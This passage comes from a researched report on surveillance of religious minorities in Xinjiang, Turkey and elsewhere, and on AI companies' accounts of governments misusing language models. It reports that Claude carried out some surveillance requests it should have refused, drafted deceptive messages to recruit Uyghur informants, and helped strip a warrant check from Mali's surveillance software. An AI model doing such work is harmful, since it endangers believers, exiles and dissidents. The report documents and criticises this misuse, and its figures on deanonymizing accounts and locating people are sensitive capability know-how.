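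The Karakax List, a leaked spreadsheet from a county in Hotan, records why officials had interned 311 people and whether they should be released. All 311 had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned, so they are not a random sample. Zenz also counted detained relatives mentioned in the file, for a total of 484 detainees, and found a stated reason for 472. The most common reason was breaking the birth-control rules, followed by being "untrustworthy", religion and links abroad. A notification from the platform ranked sixth.

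Officials called 116 of the 484 "untrustworthy", and for 88 people this was effectively the only reason. The label usually meant that they were young, and a typical entry was "untrustworthy person born in the 80s" or 90s. One person had applied for a passport but never travelled, and officials wrote that there was nothing unusual about him. Another had accidentally opened a foreign website by following a link.

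Religious reasons were most common among older detainees. Human Rights Watch (2020) quotes entries from the list such as "He prayed after each meal" and "His wife wore veils." Officials also recorded each person's "religious inheritance circle", meaning who had taught him his faith, how often he prayed and whether he fasted in Ramadan. They could get this information without informants by going into homes and asking.

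Very few entries concern political violence. The China Project's *New leaks show how China targeted Muslims for internment* reports that Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur activist in Norway who checked names on the list, found only three cases connected with separatism. On the Aksu list, officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of detentions. About four in five of these people were detained because of something a relative had done, and the list records no accusation that any of them committed, supported or planned violence.

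The Police Files name some of the people affected by such decisions. The youngest person in the published photographs, Rahile Omer, was 14 when police first detained her. The platform had flagged her for a connection with an existing case, apparently her father's. It flagged Tunsagul Nurmemet, who was 21, on 25 June 2017, the last day of the week that the bulletin covers. Officials left her at home at first because she was breastfeeding, so the bulletin may count her among the people they were temporarily unable to detain. They detained her in August, and in December she was sentenced to 16 years for crimes such as "gathering a crowd to disrupt the social order".

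### What Beijing says, and what would test it

The Chinese government says the campaign stopped terrorism, and it did face a real problem. Nearly 200 people died in riots in Urumqi in 2009, and a bombing at a market there in 2014 killed dozens. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested almost 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and it says there have been no attacks since the end of 2016. Human Rights Watch warns that the government's control of information makes the violence hard to investigate, and that Chinese law defines terrorism so broadly that a veil or an "abnormal" beard can count as extremism.

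Even if there were no attacks after 2016, that would not show that the platform could recognise future attackers. A government that locked up 12% of adults at random would also lock up about 12% of any future attackers, and would frighten many of the rest. To test the system's predictions, researchers would need to know how many of the people it flagged went on to plan violence when officials left them alone, and how many attackers it missed. The Chinese government has published neither figure. The region's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, doubted that anyone could tell when a detainee was safe to release, and said in a May 2017 speech that some might still not have changed after three or five years.

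The best evidence about accuracy comes from phone searches. Human Rights Watch (2023) examined a police list of 50,000 "violent and terrorist" files. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police in Urumqi searched 1.2 million phones for these files nearly 11 million times, or about nine times per phone. According to China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation*, they found matching files on the phones of about 1,400 residents, which is about one phone in 850.

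Most of those few matches were harmless too. According to Gizmodo, 57% of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched were common religious material such as readings of the Quran, 9% contained explicit violence and 4% called for violence. Searching a whole population for something rare is usually difficult, but the police list made it much harder because it included scripture, which the software correctly found.

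### Whether the leaked files are genuine

Researchers checked whether the leaks were genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on the Aksu list as close relatives. Zenz matched 337 people on the Karakax List with names and identity numbers in other government files and in a database that a Chinese surveillance company had left unsecured. He calculated that a forger inventing valid identity numbers for the county would match a real resident only about once in 17.6 attempts, so 337 chance matches are practically impossible. Zenz acknowledges that a forger with a real population register could pass the same test, but that forger would also have needed to know the campaign's internal vocabulary and procedures.

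Zenz is a controversial witness. He works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, compares the campaign to a witch-hunt and is under Chinese sanctions. But teams from 13 news organisations checked the Police Files themselves, including by matching photographs of buildings with satellite images. The files contain thousands of police photographs of detainees, along with speeches whose dates and occasions fit public reports. It is hard to think of anyone who could have faked all this. The documents also agree with each other, although they came from different places and at least two sources.

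### Xinjiang since 2019

In December 2019 officials announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. In Karakax, at least three camps had already removed their watchtowers and razor wire by the summer of 2019, and about three-quarters of the 311 people on the list had been recommended for release. People who were released often remained under close supervision. Of 230 release decisions, 38 sent people to work in an industrial park, and one person could work there but not graduate. Many other detainees went from the camps to prison with long sentences. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejects that conclusion.

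The government has not announced the platform's closure. Officials in Turpan have used it to choose politically reliable people for factory work in other provinces. In January 2020, CETC had a contract worth nearly $43 million for a system with the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. It is unclear how the authorities there use it.

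In September 2025, an Associated Press investigation found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, and that their technology had helped police track and grade almost every Uyghur in Xinjiang (Fortune, 2025). The investigation drew on emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance firm. Reporters checked the emails and database against phone numbers and company records, according to The Independent.

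The lists and police files from inside Xinjiang all end by 2019, so outsiders know far less about how police there choose people in 2026 than about how they chose them in 2017.

### ByLock and the Gülen movement

Turkey's purge also followed a real attack, a coup attempt on 15 July 2016 in which part of the army bombed the parliament and killed about 250 people. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim preacher who lived in Pennsylvania until his death in 2024 and denied ordering the coup. His movement ran schools, newspapers and a bank, and many of its followers held posts in the police, the courts and the army. Some hid their allegiance, so prosecutors needed a way to identify members.

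Turkish authorities used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, to identify members of the Gülen movement. The app was released in 2014 and was available for a time from ordinary app stores. Turkey's intelligence agency obtained data from the app's server, and the authorities listed people whose phones or internet lines had connected to it. In 2017 the Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, held that the movement had designed ByLock for its members alone. Courts across Turkey then treated use of the app as proof of membership in an armed terrorist organisation, for which a common sentence was six years and three months.

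On 27 December 2017 the chief prosecutor in Ankara admitted that 11,480 phone numbers were on the lists by mistake. Hidden code known as Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") in other apps had connected these phones to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge. One of the apps gave prayer times and another showed the direction of Mecca, so some people were suspected of belonging to a forbidden religious movement because they used apps for prayer. The prosecutor said the movement had planted the code to hide its real members among other people. Lawyers and forensic experts working for defendants had uncovered much of the evidence, but some of their clients had already lost their jobs and spent months in prison by the time the prosecutor admitted the mistake.

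The Turkish authorities identified about 100,000 ByLock users, so the admitted mistakes are roughly a tenth of the list. The true error rate could be higher, since this count covers only one kind of mistake. It also excludes people who knowingly used the app but had no part in a coup or any other crime.

### The FETÖ-Meter

The Turkish armed forces went further and gave people scores, a method the lawyers Emre Turkut and Ali Yıldız describe in *Algorithmic Persecution in Turkey's Post-Coup Crackdown* (2021), published by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Cihat Yaycı, an admiral, developed an Excel spreadsheet called the FETÖ-Meter, after the government's name for the Gülen movement, the "Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation". Its 97 main criteria and 290 sub-criteria covered such things as a person's marriage, education, promotions, bank accounts and children's schools. It also covered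 relatives and neighbours. According to Turkut and Yıldız, who strongly criticise the purge, the military used it to profile about 810,000 people, including retired officers and family members.

The FETÖ-Meter needed no AI. Once clerks had gathered the records, an ordinary office computer could rank the whole officer corps. The government has not published a test of the system's accuracy, and a fair test would be hard to design because the movement kept no public list of members. Checking the scores against ByLock records would only compare one doubtful sign of membership with another. Some of the criteria may well have helped identify real followers, since people who trust a movement do send their children to its schools, but a parent may also choose a school for its good exam results.

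### What a mistake cost an official

Neither government has shown that its system could predict who was dangerous, but both detained people anyway. They could do so because officials faced little risk of punishment for acting on a wrong flag. In Xinjiang, inspectors reprimanded a township in 2018 for starting to investigate a mother eight days late, after her one-year grace period for breastfeeding had ended. The leaked files show no similar reprimand for detaining someone harmless. In Turkey, an emergency decree of July 2016 freed officials from legal liability for decisions made under it. An official in either country who let a real enemy go could expect to lose his career, so it was safer to detain people who had been flagged.

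More accurate software would not have changed those incentives, and in Xinjiang it might only have found more people who prayed, wore veils or had relatives abroad. In Turkey, better data would have spared the 11,480, but only because somebody could challenge the list. Turkish defendants had lawyers, experts and a press that still reported some of their findings, while detainees in the Xinjiang camps had no lawyer and no hearing.

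### The Strasbourg judgment

Turkish defendants could also go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. One who did was Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher from Kayseri. A Turkish court had sentenced him in 2017 to six years and three months in prison. The main evidence was his alleged use of ByLock, but the court also cited his account at the movement's bank and his membership of a trade union and an association linked to the movement.

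On 26 September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* that Turkey had violated the applicant's rights in three ways. By eleven votes to six, it found a breach of the rule that nobody may be punished without law. Turkish law required proof that a person had knowingly and willingly joined a terrorist organisation, but the courts had in effect assumed this from the use of the ByLock app. By sixteen to one, the judges found the trial unfair because the Turkish courts had not given Yalçınkaya the raw ByLock data or dealt properly with his request to have it independently examined. They also held unanimously that using his lawful union membership against him had violated his freedom of association.

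The judges accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary messaging app and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement, but they objected to treating that connection as proof of everything else. Because about 8,500 similar cases were pending in Strasbourg, they told Turkey to fix the problem generally.

Turkey has resisted the ruling. President Erdoğan called it the last straw, and Turkish courts have largely kept their earlier approach. In September 2024 the court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya, convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found the same violations in the cases of 239 more people.

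## Reports of AI systems already used against religious communities

The leaked police files from Xinjiang end by 2019, three years before ChatGPT made large language models widely available. Most of what outsiders know about how security services use these models comes from the American companies that make them. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its model Claude. One part covers surveillance operations that the company found and stopped between January and July. Some were linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali, and others to commercial firms.

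Outsiders can check this evidence much less thoroughly than the Xinjiang leaks, because they can read Anthropic's summaries but not the conversations behind them.

### The religious affairs desk

The case Anthropic calls GTG-14020 is the clearest example so far of a language model being used against religious groups. A group of accounts, which the company links to a Chinese government intelligence operation, used Claude to write Chinese-language dossiers on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora across Asia. The subjects included senior Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. Some subjects were private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. *Chińskie władze wykorzystują AI do inwigilowania Kościoła.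 Działają też na Zachodzie* (2026), an article on the Polish Catholic news site PCh24.pl, reports that the accounts also studied Christian missionary networks linking mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

One operator ran four streams of work at once. The operator collected material in several languages from Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and foreign ones such as Facebook and LinkedIn, then used Claude to translate it, summarise it and fit it into the office's templates. The results looked like ordinary government paperwork and included "personnel research drafts", "clue reports" and a daily digest of events.

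The operator also told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult". Stasi officers in Magdeburg had interpreted their evidence through party doctrine. This operator put the doctrine in the instructions, so the dossiers' conclusions would have been the same regardless of the evidence.

Each template asked for the target's activities connected with China, any scandals, and a *zhuāshǒu*, literally something to grip. Chinese officials use the word broadly for a practical way to approach a task, but listed next to "scandals" it almost certainly means a way to put pressure on someone, which is how Anthropic reads it. Stasi officers were also looking for ways to apply pressure when they asked about a pastor's children or his relatives in the West.

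The accounts gathered birth dates, birthplaces and immigration dates, as well as floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings. A floor plan isn't needed to write a profile of a cardinal, but it would help someone enter or bug the building. Anthropic does not report that anyone tried to do so.

People post their own material on all the platforms that Anthropic lists. An analyst who knew the languages could have compiled these dossiers by hand, but more slowly. The operator therefore saved a great deal of labour but gained no source inside any of these communities, and a cardinal's public posts give little idea of what he says to other cardinals in private.

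### From many teams to one office

Anthropic says in the overview to its surveillance cases that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* and PCh24.pl repeated the claim. If the claim is right, it is the strongest evidence yet that AI can remove the limit that staffing puts on surveillance of religious groups.

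The case study describes one operator doing the work of a team, but it does not show how Anthropic established this and gives no earlier staff numbers or monthly count. Claude's records could hardly show how many analysts the unit had employed before it used Claude, so the comparison probably came from something a user typed or uploaded. An official describing a new system to his superiors has good reason to exaggerate what it saves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced the same difficulty with a network of scammers. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that the main evidence of the network's impact was the scammers' own inputs, which OpenAI could not verify.

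The number also depends on what counts as an investigation. At 2,000 a month, one person working 22 eight-hour days would have just over five minutes for each, enough to forward a dossier but hardly enough to check it. An office of ten would have nearly an hour for each. Thousands a month is easy to believe if an investigation is a page summarising somebody's posts, but such a page is worth much less than the word "investigation" suggests.

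Anthropic sells Claude, so its report that one operator with Claude can replace a team of analysts is partly an advertisement. But the company admits that its safeguards worked unevenly and that Claude carried out some surveillance requests it should have refused. The rest of the account is more credible because this admission doesn't help Anthropic sell Claude.

Other Chinese operations still employ many people. In February 2026 OpenAI described a campaign against critics of the government at home and abroad, which it had discovered through the account of someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The campaign employed at least hundreds of staff, who ran thousands of fake accounts and also used AI models on their own computers. Both reports can be true, because writing a dossier from public posts is easier to automate than forging documents or harassing people across scores of websites.

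### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic suspected the Chinese state in the religious affairs case mainly because the users appeared to be in China, the targets matched the priorities of the party's religious affairs and united front offices, and one user said he was an information security officer for the state. The company did not name an institution. A private contractor could have produced the same paperwork, and Anthropic thinks contractors probably ran two of the other Chinese operations, with low confidence in one case and medium confidence in the other. If a contractor was responsible, the dossiers might be samples written to win a customer, and officials might never act on them.

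According to PCh24.pl, the security firm Recorded Future reported in July 2020 that hackers it linked to Beijing had attacked the Vatican and the Catholic diocese of Hong Kong. The attacks came in the months before the Vatican and China renewed their agreement on appointing bishops, when China would have wanted to know the church's negotiating position.

Nobody has reported what happened to the people in the dossiers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it cannot track a document after a user has copied it. Many of the people live in places where Chinese police cannot simply arrest them, which still gives them some protection. Chinese authorities would have to pressure them through a scandal, a visa or a relative in China.

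### Smaller operations in the same report

Several other cases in Anthropic's report affected religious or ethnic minorities along with other targets.

| Who ran it, in Anthropic's view | Communities affected | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor for Chinese government clients | Religious organisations, ethnic minorities, diaspora communities, dissidents | 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day |
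| A local Chinese state security bureau | Uyghur advocacy groups and venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, among others | Daily briefings |
| Two Iranian security units | Iranians at home and opponents abroad | 6,388 people profiled in a year, by one unit's own count |
| An Iran-linked actor | People in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Hundreds of people, many from an existing list |

These numbers are small compared with the weekly lists from the Xinjiang platform. A clerk could read 30 articles a day without a computer. Claude helped the contractor mostly with the writing. It scored each article for political sensitivity and turned it into a briefing in official language.

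The Iranian units used Claude for analysis and programming. One unit ran software on 155,216 Twitter posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts to watch. The other built tools for identifying people online, including a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times. Both supplied data to a shared system in which each person's file had a field for beliefs and another for "action". Anthropic does not report what the "action" field contained.

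### Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria

Anthropic's case GTG-14010 suggests that AI can help with the first steps of finding well-placed informants. An operator who wanted information on Uyghur fighters who had joined Syria's new army used separate software to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then turned the messages into profiles in Chinese and marked people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause.

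The operator, who did not speak Arabic, then kept up conversations with people in Syria for several days. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and advised on how convincing the deception was. The operator offered to pay for reports on the armed units. In the past, a service would have needed at least a fluent speaker for this, and probably someone who knew the country.

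Anthropic does not report that anybody agreed to inform. Someone who did would have had a strong reason to make things up. Paid informants such as Craig Monteilh produced poor evidence even though their handlers met them and shared their language. An operator in China who reads everything in translation is less able to notice that a story has changed or that a supposed fighter has never held a rifle. The case is good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to approach people, but it does not show whether informants recruited this way would be well placed or truthful.

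The operator also singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang. Pressuring people through their relatives depends on Chinese police, who can visit the family, and a language model adds little to it.

China has a stronger security argument for this operation than for watching cardinals. It regards these Uyghur units as terrorists, and many intelligence services would try to recruit people close to an armed group. But the operator also used the same accounts to locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and plan a campaign to discredit diaspora journalists, notably at the *Uyghur Post*. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

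### A surveillance platform for Mali

In Mali, one of the world's poorer countries, one person seems to have done much of the engineering for a national surveillance system with Claude's help. Anthropic believes the person was an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service.

The system, called Lakana 360, draws on call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognise a speaker's voice after a change of SIM card, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. One component uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and Anthropic says that the consultant had the warrant check removed from that component.

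None of the people or groups Anthropic mentions in Mali is religious, but software that infers secret meetings from phone data can identify a prayer group as easily as a branch of a political party. Religious leaders also matter in Malian politics. The best-known leader of the mass protests in 2020 was an imam, Mahmoud Dicko.

The Malian case also shows that banning an account can do little to stop surveillance. Claude helped write the software, but other models running on the intelligence service's own computers produced the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with programming, but the platform kept running.

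The shortage was of engineers, not of people to listen and translate. Poor states used to have to buy such systems from foreign suppliers, who could refuse or attract publicity. It is harder to say how well Lakana 360 works, because Anthropic saw the consultant build it but could not see the service use it. Ambitious government software often does less than its designers promised. Minxin Pei's doubts about exporting Chinese surveillance also apply here, since a service with few officers can make only limited use of a dossier on every phone number. But even a few officers can do serious harm with good files, and Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

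### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that a user probably connected to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare travel bookings with police records and warn officials when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were traveling. The user did not define "high-risk".

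A system like that would only have to compare two lists, which doesn't require a language model. The user asked ChatGPT to help write the proposal but never asked for help building the system. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it or that the government had wanted it. The request is still useful evidence of intent, because the user evidently expected an official to find nothing strange in a proposal to track an ethnic group's travel.

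OpenAI found a similar division of labour in other cases. A second user wanted promotional material for a tool that would scan Western social media for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) had earlier described accounts, probably from China, that wrote sales pitches and corrected code for a monitoring tool running on other companies' models. Their operators said they had used it to send Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*. One of the models they used was a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama.

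The two companies also describe adoption differently. In October 2025, OpenAI said its findings, which it called a "limited snapshot", were consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions using it on a large scale. Less than a year later, Anthropic wrote that states were fully integrating AI into their security bureaucracies. Anthropic's best example is a local Chinese security bureau that wrote a manual on using AI for surveillance.

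Adoption may well have grown in that time, as the models became much more capable. But a manual from one bureau, while strong evidence about that bureau, is rather weak evidence about the thousands of other police and security offices in China. Each AI company sees only its own users, and the most heavily automated offices may not be among them. In OpenAI's February 2026 case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

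### Religious censorship and the Nanjing project

Chinese officials have been fairly open about wanting AI to make up for a shortage of staff to police religion online. People originally did this work by hand. By 2023, China had 1.05 billion internet users, and platforms such as WeChat and Weibo had turned to AI because human reviewers could not keep up, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The authorities continued to recruit people specifically to review religious content, as Trenton Monitor's *China deploys hundreds of auditors to monitor religious activities online* reported in 2022.

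In June 2026 the official social media account of the National Religious Affairs Administration published an article about a computing centre at Southeast University in Nanjing. AsiaNews' *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas* reports that the centre's task is to use generative AI to find religious ideas that diverge from what the party wants religions to teach. The new models would assess the meaning of a passage, whereas older filters search for forbidden words, which a preacher can avoid. PCh24.pl adds that one aim was to ease the shortage of staff who monitor religious content.

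AsiaNews is hardly neutral, since it belongs to a Catholic missionary institute that the 2020 hackers also attacked, but it is reporting what a Chinese government agency chose to publish. The researchers want a new computing centre, which gives them a reason to stress that the state is short of staff. Even so, the account is consistent with the hiring of hundreds of reviewers four years earlier. The account describes a plan and includes no figures on how accurately the models distinguish permitted sermons from forbidden ones.

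The software may not need to be very accurate for much of the material. AsiaNews (2025) describes rules that bar clergy from preaching through livestreams, short videos or WeChat groups, except on official websites. The rules also bar them from holding online services or teaching courses with religious overtones, such as meditation. A sermon can therefore be illegal because of where the priest posted it, regardless of what he said. Software only has to recognise a sermon and check the address, which is far easier than spotting a future attacker.

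Judging unusual or coded passages is harder, and so is working in minority languages. Lopez and Ottinger cite the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that has studied Chinese AI and human rights, which says AI is already deeply integrated into China's surveillance. But they argue that AI is worse at policing minority-language content than people assume. The models Lopez tested did not reliably apply restrictions on hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. China is collecting more minority-language data to close this gap, but Lopez and Ottinger think the improvement has not yet reached commercial models. Models that only the police use could be better. For now, Tibetan and Uyghur preachers may get some protection from their languages, but that protection is likely to shrink as the data improves.

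### Cheaper surveillance of the same people

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. His report likewise says that nearly all the state-aligned operators targeted communities their governments had long pursued, including Tibetans and Falun Gong. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) also highlights this finding. In a 2025 CNN story carried by KRDO, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo similarly said that China's Communist Party had long watched its population and was now hoping AI could help it "get a little bit better".

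The history of these groups supports Klein. China banned Falun Gong decades before it had language models, and its police were already sorting Uyghurs by computer in 2017. However, the way companies find such operations would also tend to turn up cases involving groups already known to be targets. Anthropic linked the religious affairs desk to the Chinese state partly because its targets matched the state's known priorities. If an office had used Claude to watch a group not associated with Chinese repression, investigators would have found it harder to recognise the work as state surveillance.

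Klein's point is also about which groups governments choose, and doesn't address how many people they watch within each group. An office will write a dossier on a cardinal even if it takes an analyst two days, but it probably won't write one on a college instructor until the work takes only a few minutes. Anthropic found private citizens among the targets of the religious affairs desk, but without the unit's older files nobody can tell whether it would have ignored them before. If software takes over enough of the desk work, China could extend the watch lists that Pei considered close to their limit, and watch more believers without targeting any new faiths.

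## Controlled tests of what AI can do

AI companies can see what a security service asks of their models, but they can rarely tell whether the resulting dossiers are accurate. Researchers can measure accuracy by testing a system on material for which they already know the answers, but this material is usually cleaner than what the police collect.

### Transcribing sermons and conversations

Many tests of speech recognition use recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and the best systems now get few words wrong on them. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same systems on ordinary talk. They collected 690 hours of speech from YouTube, had people transcribe it, and ran more than a dozen commercial and open systems on it. The table gives the lowest word error any system achieved, counting words it got wrong, missed or added.

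| Language | Reading aloud | YouTube speech |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 25.2% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8% | 37.1% |

For other kinds of Arabic, the lowest error on YouTube speech ranged from 14% for Syrian to 51% for Moroccan. An open model from Meta had the lowest error on Egyptians reading aloud, at 8%, but its error on the Egyptian videos was 52%.

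A sermon probably falls somewhere between the two. One person speaks at length, often into a microphone, but an informant's hidden recorder would also pick up echoes and other voices. A poor transcript may show that a preacher talked about an election, but it can't establish what he said about it.

A misheard name can put a remark in the wrong person's surveillance file. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) tested six commercial transcription systems on 250 phone calls in five languages, including Turkish and Mandarin. In the calls, people gave names, email addresses and codes to an AI banking assistant. The best system changed the meaning of 11.9% of what callers said, and all six did worst in Mandarin.

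AI transcribes less common languages even less accurately. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's account of its open speech models, reports that the largest model gets no more than one character in ten wrong in 78% of 1,570 languages. In languages with less than ten hours of training recordings, it gets an average of 18% of characters wrong. Error rates can also be high in widely spoken languages. Tens of millions of people speak Pashto, but according to *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), even a model built for the language gets about a third of the words wrong when people read aloud.

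Moore and Li (2026), in *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes*, trained five small models on 17 people reading in the Lhasa dialect of Tibetan. When new speakers read similar material, the best model got 7.5% of characters wrong. On recordings in the Amdo and Kham dialects, the models got between 47% and 66% wrong. Dialect only partly explains these errors, since even the best model got 38% wrong on a different set of Lhasa recordings. Extra training on Amdo speech cut the lowest error on one set to about 10%. For Kham, which had far fewer recordings, extra training increased the character error.

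A language that speech recognition software handles poorly gives its speakers some protection from surveillance, but that protection can disappear quickly. In *BaltiVoice*, Ali (2026), working alone, trained an open model to transcribe Balti, a relative of Tibetan spoken by a mostly Muslim population in northern Pakistan. Before training, the model added so many words that its errors outnumbered the words spoken. After training on less than 17 hours of people reading aloud, its word error rate fell to 25%. A security service with years of intercepted calls could do the same, though it would first have to pay people to transcribe some of them.

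### Translating and sorting text

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Minzu University of China in Beijing tested 14 language models on 17 kinds of task in written Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*. These are the languages of three closely watched peoples.

| Task (best score out of 100) | Tibetan | Uyghur | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts by topic | 87 | 86 | 85 |
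| Translating to and from Chinese | 56 | 46 | 35 |
| Answering questions about the culture | 48 | 55 | 16 |

The sorting scores show the percentage of texts that the best model put in the correct category out of seven. The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation, so a good translation that uses different words loses points. The translation scores varied widely between models. In Tibetan, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.

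For surveillance, the gap between the sorting and translation scores matters more than either score. An office looking for religious texts among Uyghur messages needs a model only to sort them, which is the easier task, and can send what it finds to a human translator. That would save most of the reading, although, judging by the low culture scores, a model could easily misread a proverb or a line of prayer.

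All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Chinese police also don't have to rely on general chatbots. In *CUTE*, Zhuang and Sun (2025) describe dedicated systems for translating between Chinese and minority languages as mature. Such claims are hard to check from outside, partly because few tests exist. *Tibetan Language and AI* (2025), a survey of the field, found only one standardised test of how well language models understand Tibetan.

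### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Someone who cannot worship openly may discuss their faith online under a false name. Until recently, identifying them could take an investigator hours, so the police would do it only for someone important.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent with web search could identify people from anonymized accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers chose 338 users who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names and links. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

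In a second experiment, researchers used an AI system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

But these people had not been hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say most anonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. Their results on Reddit, a discussion site, give some idea of the difficulty. They split each user's comments about films into two profiles and asked the system to match them. When 90% of the matches it made were correct, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A believer who posts often and in detail is therefore far more exposed than one who posts rarely.

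Lermen and colleagues see no reason why the agent would make more wrong guesses about careful users than about careless ones. But if it makes fewer correct guesses and the same number of wrong ones, a larger share of its answers will be wrong. If the agent had named only 34 of the 338 users correctly and still named 25 wrongly, more than 40% of its answers would have been wrong.

### Reading a movement's messages

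Anthropic has tested its own models on work that intelligence analysts do. Its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes 200 tasks built from invented social media posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, the most accurate model at both jobs, finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

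Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the people in the posts took more care to hide.

The speed is the most convincing part of this result because it depends little on whether the posts are realistic. The accuracy is less certain because another AI model wrote the posts, and Anthropic says they sound artificial and repetitive. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as a comparison between models rather than a forecast of their performance in real use.

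The same evaluations also tested how well models can locate people, this time with real data. Mythos Preview guessed where 6,000 photographs from the website Flickr were taken, with the location data removed. Half its guesses were within 37 kilometres of the right place, and 24% were within one kilometre. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street scenes, have a median error of 151 kilometres, though they play with different pictures.

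Anthropic also tested how well six models could locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each person's posts. The best model had a median error of about 20 kilometres, accurate enough to identify a city but not a congregation. For 135 users (8%), at least one model guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Most of those users had mentioned a street, a student hall or a named venue, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 results mostly to luck. The test rules limited what the models could search for, so a determined user might get better results.

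A government can usually get a resident's location from the phone company. Locating people from their posts and photographs would help it most against exiles and foreign clergy, whose phone records are harder to get.

### Working out who is a believer

In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one Christian and one Muslim, their model could tell which was which 82% of the time. Picking out the Muslims in a population where they are a small minority is much harder. The volunteers had also stated their religion on their profiles, whereas people who hide their faith would presumably avoid liking religious pages.

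Language models can infer personal traits from ordinary writing alone. The best-known test, by Robin Staab and colleagues, used 520 real Reddit profiles and eight traits (*SPARC*, 2026). Lermen and colleagues cite a later system that extracts personal details from anonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Staab's test covered traits such as location, occupation and income but not religion, so it is only indirect evidence about whether models can identify believers. *SPARC* adds that researchers had not yet explored what models can infer from transcribed speech, the kind of text that bugging a prayer meeting would produce.

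High average scores can hide a reliance on stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts whose authors did not write the way people expect for their age. The models misjudged the authors' ages, were overconfident, and did not correct themselves when explaining their reasoning. The test used only three texts, too few to give an error rate.

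The same paper describes a 2025 study in which Wyss and Overdorf examined software that guesses who wrote a text. When the true author was not among the candidates, the software tended to choose someone from the author's demographic group. If that also holds for religion, police using such software would often suspect another member of the author's faith.

### Face recognition across ethnic groups

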